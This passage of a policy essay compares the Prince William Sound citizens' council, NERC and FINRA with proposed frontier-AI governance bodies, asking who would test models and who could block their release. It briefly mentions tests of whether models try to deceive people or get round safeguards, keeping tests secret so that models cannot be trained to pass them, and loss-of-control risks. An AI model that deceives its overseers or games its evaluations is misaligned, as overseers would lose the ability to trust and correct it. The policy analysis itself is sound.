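The operator was the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which belongs to a group of oil companies and also runs the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Under heavy public pressure after the spill, Alyeska agreed to pay for a citizens' council and signed a contract with it in February 1990. The arrangement partly followed the one at Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in Scotland's Shetland Islands where local people already had a role in environmental oversight.

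Congress put the idea into law that August, in section 5002 of the Oil Pollution Act. Congress blamed the disaster partly on complacency among the industry and government staff who were supposed to watch the terminal and its tankers. The act provided for citizens' councils at Prince William Sound and Cook Inlet. It let the existing group serve as the council for the sound if the president certified it each year and Alyeska funded it for as long as the pipeline operated.

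### Who sits on the council, and who pays

The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council has 18 member organisations, including cities such as Valdez, Cordova and Kodiak, the Alaska Native villages of Chenega and Tatitlek, and groups that represent fishing, fish hatcheries, tourism and conservation. Each member chooses its own representative on the board, so a fisherman on the council answers to other fishermen rather than to Alyeska. State and federal agencies send non-voting representatives to the meetings.

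Alyeska paid $2 million in the first year, and its annual payments have since grown to roughly $4 million. The money pays for offices in Anchorage and Valdez, full-time staff and outside scientists. Volunteers with local or technical knowledge sit on committees on matters such as tanker traffic and spill response.

The contract is meant to stop Alyeska from using its funding to control the council. It gives Alyeska no authority over how the council operates, and it lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline. The contract also gives the council the same access to the terminal as government regulators. If Alyeska stopped paying, the act's default rules would apply again. Under those rules, the spill plans for the tankers and the terminal are valid only while the industry funds the council. The tankers need valid plans to operate, so ending the payments would risk stopping Alyeska's own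 business.

There is some evidence that these protections work. After Alyeska employees came to the council with concerns, it commissioned a report on safety at the Valdez terminal and published the critical findings in 2023. A council that feared for its budget would probably have handled the complaints more quietly. But the council and Alyeska still have to negotiate the amount of funding every few years, and people who work closely together for decades may become reluctant to offend one another.

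Each year the Coast Guard, acting on the president's behalf, decides whether to certify the council. It considers whether the council still promotes the act's goals and broadly represents the communities and interests in the area. It also asks the public for comments, which gives a village or business that feels left out a regular chance to complain to someone other than the council. The council submits a full application every three years and a shorter one in the years between.

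### Tugs accepted, a chemical ban refused

The council's best-known success is the extension of tug escorts to double-hulled tankers. The 1990 act required two vessels to escort each loaded single-hulled tanker, so that they could steer or tow it if it lost power. The act also made the industry gradually replace those ships with double-hulled tankers, which the escort rule did not cover. The council argued that a second hull would not help a ship steer away from a reef and asked for two escorts for every loaded tanker, which Congress required in 2010.

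In the early 1990s the council took part in a study with the industry and regulators of whether the existing tugs could control a disabled tanker in bad weather. The industry brought in more powerful tugs later that decade. The sound has not had another tanker disaster since 1989, but double hulls and a large fall in oil traffic also reduced the risk, so the tugs and the council deserve only part of the credit.

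The council failed to persuade officials to give up chemical dispersants, which break an oil slick into small drops that mix with the water. Supporters say this keeps oil away from birds and beaches. In 2006 the council decided not to support using them in the sound, because it doubted that they worked well in cold water and worried about their effect on fish. The 2016 federal and state plan for Alaska still lets officials approve dispersants case by case in the sound, and approves them in advance for some waters further offshore.

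The council could do little about this decision except keep publishing research. The Oil Pollution Act bars it from suing over matters covered by section 5002, except to enforce a contract. Officials may have been right to keep the chemicals as an option, since every other method could be worse in some spills. But the fishermen who would have to live with the chemicals had no vote on the decision, even though their case was well researched.

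### Votes compared with money and access

NERC gives the companies that must follow a rule power over its wording. A FERC order can overcome their resistance, but this takes time, and FERC has to notice the problem first. The Alaskan council can raise a problem at any time, even if nobody has proposed a rule about it, and its staff can visit the terminal to check, but it cannot block anything.

The Alaskan arrangement would probably be more useful to the water utility than the power-grid one. When a new hacking model appears, the utility's main problem is that it doesn't know what the model can do and has nobody to find out. A council of small water systems with a budget of $4 million a year could employ people to study developers' test results, warn members which controllers to disconnect first and tell a developer how long repairs would take. A vote on a general testing standard would come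 up perhaps once a year, and the utility would still need someone to read the draft.

Copying the council for AI would not be easy. The communities around Prince William Sound are few and easy to identify, while a single AI model can affect water systems across the world. An unreleased model's test results also reveal much more than a rusty pipe at an oil terminal does, so a developer would want strict limits on what the council's staff could repeat. Most importantly, Alyeska keeps paying because the law gives it a strong reason to, whereas an AI developer that funded a council voluntarily could stop after the first critical report.

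Affected parties can also be given both a vote and a budget. Electricity customers already have votes at NERC but rarely use them, and paying a few shared analysts to read the drafts for them would cost far less than the Alaskan council does. In the substation ballot, votes from twelve more customers could have changed the result. An industry-funded standards body for AI, such as the one Demis Hassabis has proposed, could give hospitals and small utilities their own voting segment, but it would need to pay for their experts if it wanted them to vote.

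## Proposed American bodies for frontier AI and who would sit on them

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI that could eventually keep unsafe models off the American market. His plan does not specify seats for deployers, infrastructure operators or the public. By contrast, customers have their own voting segments when the power industry writes grid standards.

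### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis models his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a non-profit that regulates American brokers, is funded by them and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as SiliconANGLE explains. Similarly, AI developers would probably pay most of the new body's costs, which would be high because testing large models takes expensive specialists and a lot of computing power.

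The body would set the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier. It would test those models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in Executive Order 14409. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis also wants the body to help developers deal with serious weaknesses found after release and, if necessary, to coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

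Demis Hassabis's essay mentions two kinds of board member, independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that independent members, including computer scientists who have won the Turing Award, would hold a majority, and that industry and government would also have representatives. Fortune (2026) took "industry" to mean the companies that sell AI, so a bank would not qualify under that reading.

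Hassabis writes that new economic models and the values people should live by "should not be left to technologists alone", but he treats testing as a technical matter. He is mostly right about testing, though deciding what counts as a pass is only partly technical. For example, the proposed board might have no member who knew whether 30 days was long enough for the invented water utility to protect its pumps.

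The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, according to TechCentral. But Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems", and said that comparable international bodies had worked because members faced real consequences for breaking the rules. TechCentral also noted that no African government would have a voice in the body, although its decisions could determine which models reach African markets.

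Deployers would gain some predictability. If someone found a way round a model's safeguards, the developer and the body could fix the safeguards together, and customers might keep their access in the meantime. But the Commerce Department would retain the export-control powers it used against Claude Fable 5, so a sudden suspension would still be possible.

### FINRA's board and its critics

FINRA has a little over 20 governors, and its by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry ones. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, three from large firms and one from a medium-sized firm. The board appoints the public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a broker.

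Investors have long disputed how well this represents them. In 2017 the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, complained that many public governors had ties to the financial industry. FINRA can reasonably answer that its governors need to understand finance, and that most people who do have worked in it. But public governors have to be independent of brokers, not represent the brokers' customers, and investors cannot elect or remove them.

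Copying FINRA's board would therefore not give a hospital a seat, but it would let small AI developers elect their own governors.

The rules around FINRA would be more useful to affected organisations than its board. The SEC publishes most of FINRA's proposed rules for comment before approving them. Under a similar system, a utility could object to a proposed testing standard. Investors can also take a claim against a broker to FINRA's arbitrators, and the broker must take part. A deployer with the same right could seek compensation if a developer withdrew a model without good reason, but the claim would not keep the model running in the meantime. Hassabis's essay includes neither arrangement.

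Brokers can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private body probably could not take such a drastic step alone. A private AI body that kept a model off the market might face the same objection. If the government had to review each refusal, developers would get a hearing. A utility that thought a model should have failed would need a separate right to appeal, and nobody has proposed one.

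According to Fortune, Bloomberg reported that the SEC would also oversee the AI body. Fortune described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulators of this kind, which overlooks FERC's very similar relationship with NERC in the power grid. The grid is arguably the better model for AI, since many of the organisations at risk run infrastructure and NERC at least lets customers vote.

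### Who could block a release

Google later published its own plan for a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which industry would fund and government would supervise. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the plan with the positions of four other developers. Anthropic had published a detailed framework in June, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed further rules on 30 November.

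| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who could block its release |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass the body's tests |
| Google's FARO | The developer certifies its own model, and audit firms check the company once a year | Google prefers certification to a discretionary government power to block |
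| Anthropic's June framework | Qualified outside testers | A government agency |
| Amodei's November essay | Government agencies or organisations they license | A government agency, which could also block training and internal use |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI, with more resources and a central role | OpenAI does not address this |
| Meta's position | Government gets partly trained models and help from the company's technical staff | Nobody, because Meta rejects review before release |

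FARO is noticeably weaker than the body that Google's head of AI research had proposed. A developer would certify a significantly more capable model before releasing it, and auditors would at first concentrate on whether the company had followed its own stated process, which it could do even if the process was poor. Google's plan also contains three procedural protections for the companies under audit, but Pielemeier and colleagues record none for those companies' customers.

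OpenAI wants to build up CAISI, the government's testing body. It also wants every state law on frontier AI to require independent audits, incident reporting and a published safety framework, which deployers could hold the company to. OpenAI doesn't mention blocking, but it may not oppose it, because Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the leaders who accept a body that can limit access to dangerous models.

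Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release by even a month could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Under his alternative, officials would see a model during training, so they might discover a dangerous ability much earlier than 30 days before release. However, a partly trained model may lack the finished model's abilities, and a power company would learn of a dangerous ability only if officials warned it.

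Microsoft's 2023 blueprint would require licences for powerful models and "safety brakes" that let critical-infrastructure operators disengage a system that misbehaved. The brakes would help a power company that used AI to run its substations, but they would not protect the hypothetical water utility, which uses no AI, from attackers who use it.

Anthropic's framework is the most detailed of these plans. Covered developers would have to publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. Outside evaluators would test models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. Anthropic also suggests assigning evaluators to companies at random so that developers can't pick lenient ones.

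Amodei wrote in June that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Reversing a release is the "kill switch" that worries John Bailey, the Deployer Council's adviser. A power to withdraw dangerous models is hard to argue against, but the law could also specify how customers are told of a withdrawal.

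### What an "administrative process" would leave open

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly models can improve their successors, and a link between progress in capability and in safety. The limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones, according to the Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own models first.

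These rules would apply to training and internal use as well as release. This matters for organisations in the position of Hugging Face or Services Australia, which a review before release would not have protected. A risk assessment before internal use could at least have covered what the agents might do on the open internet.

HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, describes the government's power to block models as "subject to a defined administrative process". InfoCom reports that officials could use the power only under certain conditions. In American law, such a process could range from a letter giving reasons to something close to a trial. Presumably the developer would at least learn the government's objections and be able to answer them, a clear improvement on the ninety minutes Anthropic got in June.

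The phrase doesn't settle what happens to anyone else. A hospital that relied on the model might not hear about the case until it lost access. The water utility might have evidence about its controllers but nowhere to send it. It is also unclear who could appeal and whether an order would take effect during an appeal.

If the agency could block models but chose not to, a utility would have very little to challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If every frontier model instead needed the agency's approval, each approval would be a decision with a record, and someone it harmed might be able to contest it in court.

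Developers have good reason to fear that version, since rivals and campaigners could use lawsuits to delay a launch. A more modest right might be enough. The agency could invite confidential evidence from the water, power and health sectors during the first two weeks of a review, and answer any serious objection briefly in writing. Customers facing a withdrawal could ask for extra time without suspending the order. Neither step would give anyone a veto or add much to a 30-day review.

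The agency would also have to write general rules, such as the capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. It would normally do this through notice-and-comment rulemaking, so a utility could comment even if the new law did not mention utilities. HotAir reports that Amodei named CAISI as a suitable agency. CAISI has mostly been a testing body and would need many more staff to regulate as well.

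### Lawsuits and two California bills

Someone who has no say in a decision beforehand may still be able to sue afterwards, and Amodei wants to preserve this. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. He also thinks federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed.

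Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a warning, because the utility would first have to suffer an attack and then prove which model the attackers had used. But the threat of damages gives developers a reason to consider people who are not on their boards.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify developers that met their safety standards. A certified developer would have had a defence against some lawsuits for injury or damage to property. This would have given developers a strong reason to join, but people harmed by a certified model would have lost part of their best remedy. The attorney general would have judged each organisation mainly on its safety plan and its independence from the industry, rather than on whether many groups had seats, despite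 the name.

AB 1405, a bill introduced the same year by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would, as introduced, have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct to that agency. This right is small but useful where developers choose and pay their auditors. A hospital that found a serious fault in a model that had passed its audit could at least ask the state to look into the auditor.

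### Do large developers want rules that hinder their rivals?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposed rules would create a cartel, because only large, rich companies could afford to comply. The suspicion is reasonable, since big companies in many industries have supported rules that cost them little and their smaller rivals a lot. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture.

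Amodei replies, in a passage quoted by HotAir, that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". The June framework fits this description because it covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Ordinary start-ups would not meet these thresholds. Hassabis would also exempt start-ups and universities, as long as their models were below the frontier.

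The details of a bill could still change this. A critic quoted by HotAir says that Anthropic circulated sample legislation in Congress with the same 10^25 threshold, about one-hundredth of the computing that today's strongest models need. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. The low threshold would matter little if the sample bill kept the revenue and spending tests, but without them the bill could cover many companies far behind the frontier.

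Another accusation concerns the evaluators. The American Conservative points out that METR, which examined the Hugging Face breach, gets some of its money from the charity Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, one of the charity's founders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and a family connection is not evidence that its findings are wrong. But the connection is a good reason for a law that lets the government license evaluators and assign them at random, as Anthropic itself suggests.

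Deployers have their own stake in this dispute. HotAir reports that many American companies depend on Chinese open-weight models, which can be up to 30 times cheaper. Anyone can download and run these models, so a bank could keep one as a fallback in case a developer or the government withdrew its main model. Rules that pushed them off the market would make the bank more dependent on a few large suppliers. The water utility may see it differently, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after criminals have downloaded it.

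Others think Amodei's rules are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts doubt the rules would stop the most dangerous advances. Critics also noticed a gap between his essays and a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, said the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought some of its provisions were good but was not sure the bill was better than nothing.

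The evidence for the cartel theory is mixed. A company that wanted the government to keep out its rivals would be unlikely to want the government's blocking power to be weak. But a large developer might like a system with heavy paperwork and few refusals, since it can hire people to do the paperwork. Pielemeier and colleagues want governance that is inclusive, grounded in human rights and clear about who is responsible. Seats for small developers and customers would make both kinds of self-serving rule harder to pass unnoticed.

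### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, who followed President Trump in resisting new rules. Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

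The White House has not been keen on a new regulator. According to TechCentral, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would "not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Hassabis's standards body might be easier for Trump to accept than Amodei's agency, because industry would pay for most of it and developers would take part voluntarily at first.

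Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and permanently ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would settle in advance whether to allow such systems, but it would not give a hospital or a bank any role in decisions about the models that remained legal.

The three bills that Amodei specifically asked Congress to pass deal with exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They are more likely to pass than most bills because their supporters hope to attach them to the annual defence bill. None of them addresses who is consulted before an American model is released.

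Congress has not settled on a design, so companies that want a place on a new body still have time to ask for one. In its letter, the Deployer Council asks for a part in writing policy but does not specify a seat, a right to comment or a right to appeal. A legislator would find it easier to act on a specific clause, such as one requiring the body to consult small utilities and pay for the experts who answer on their behalf.
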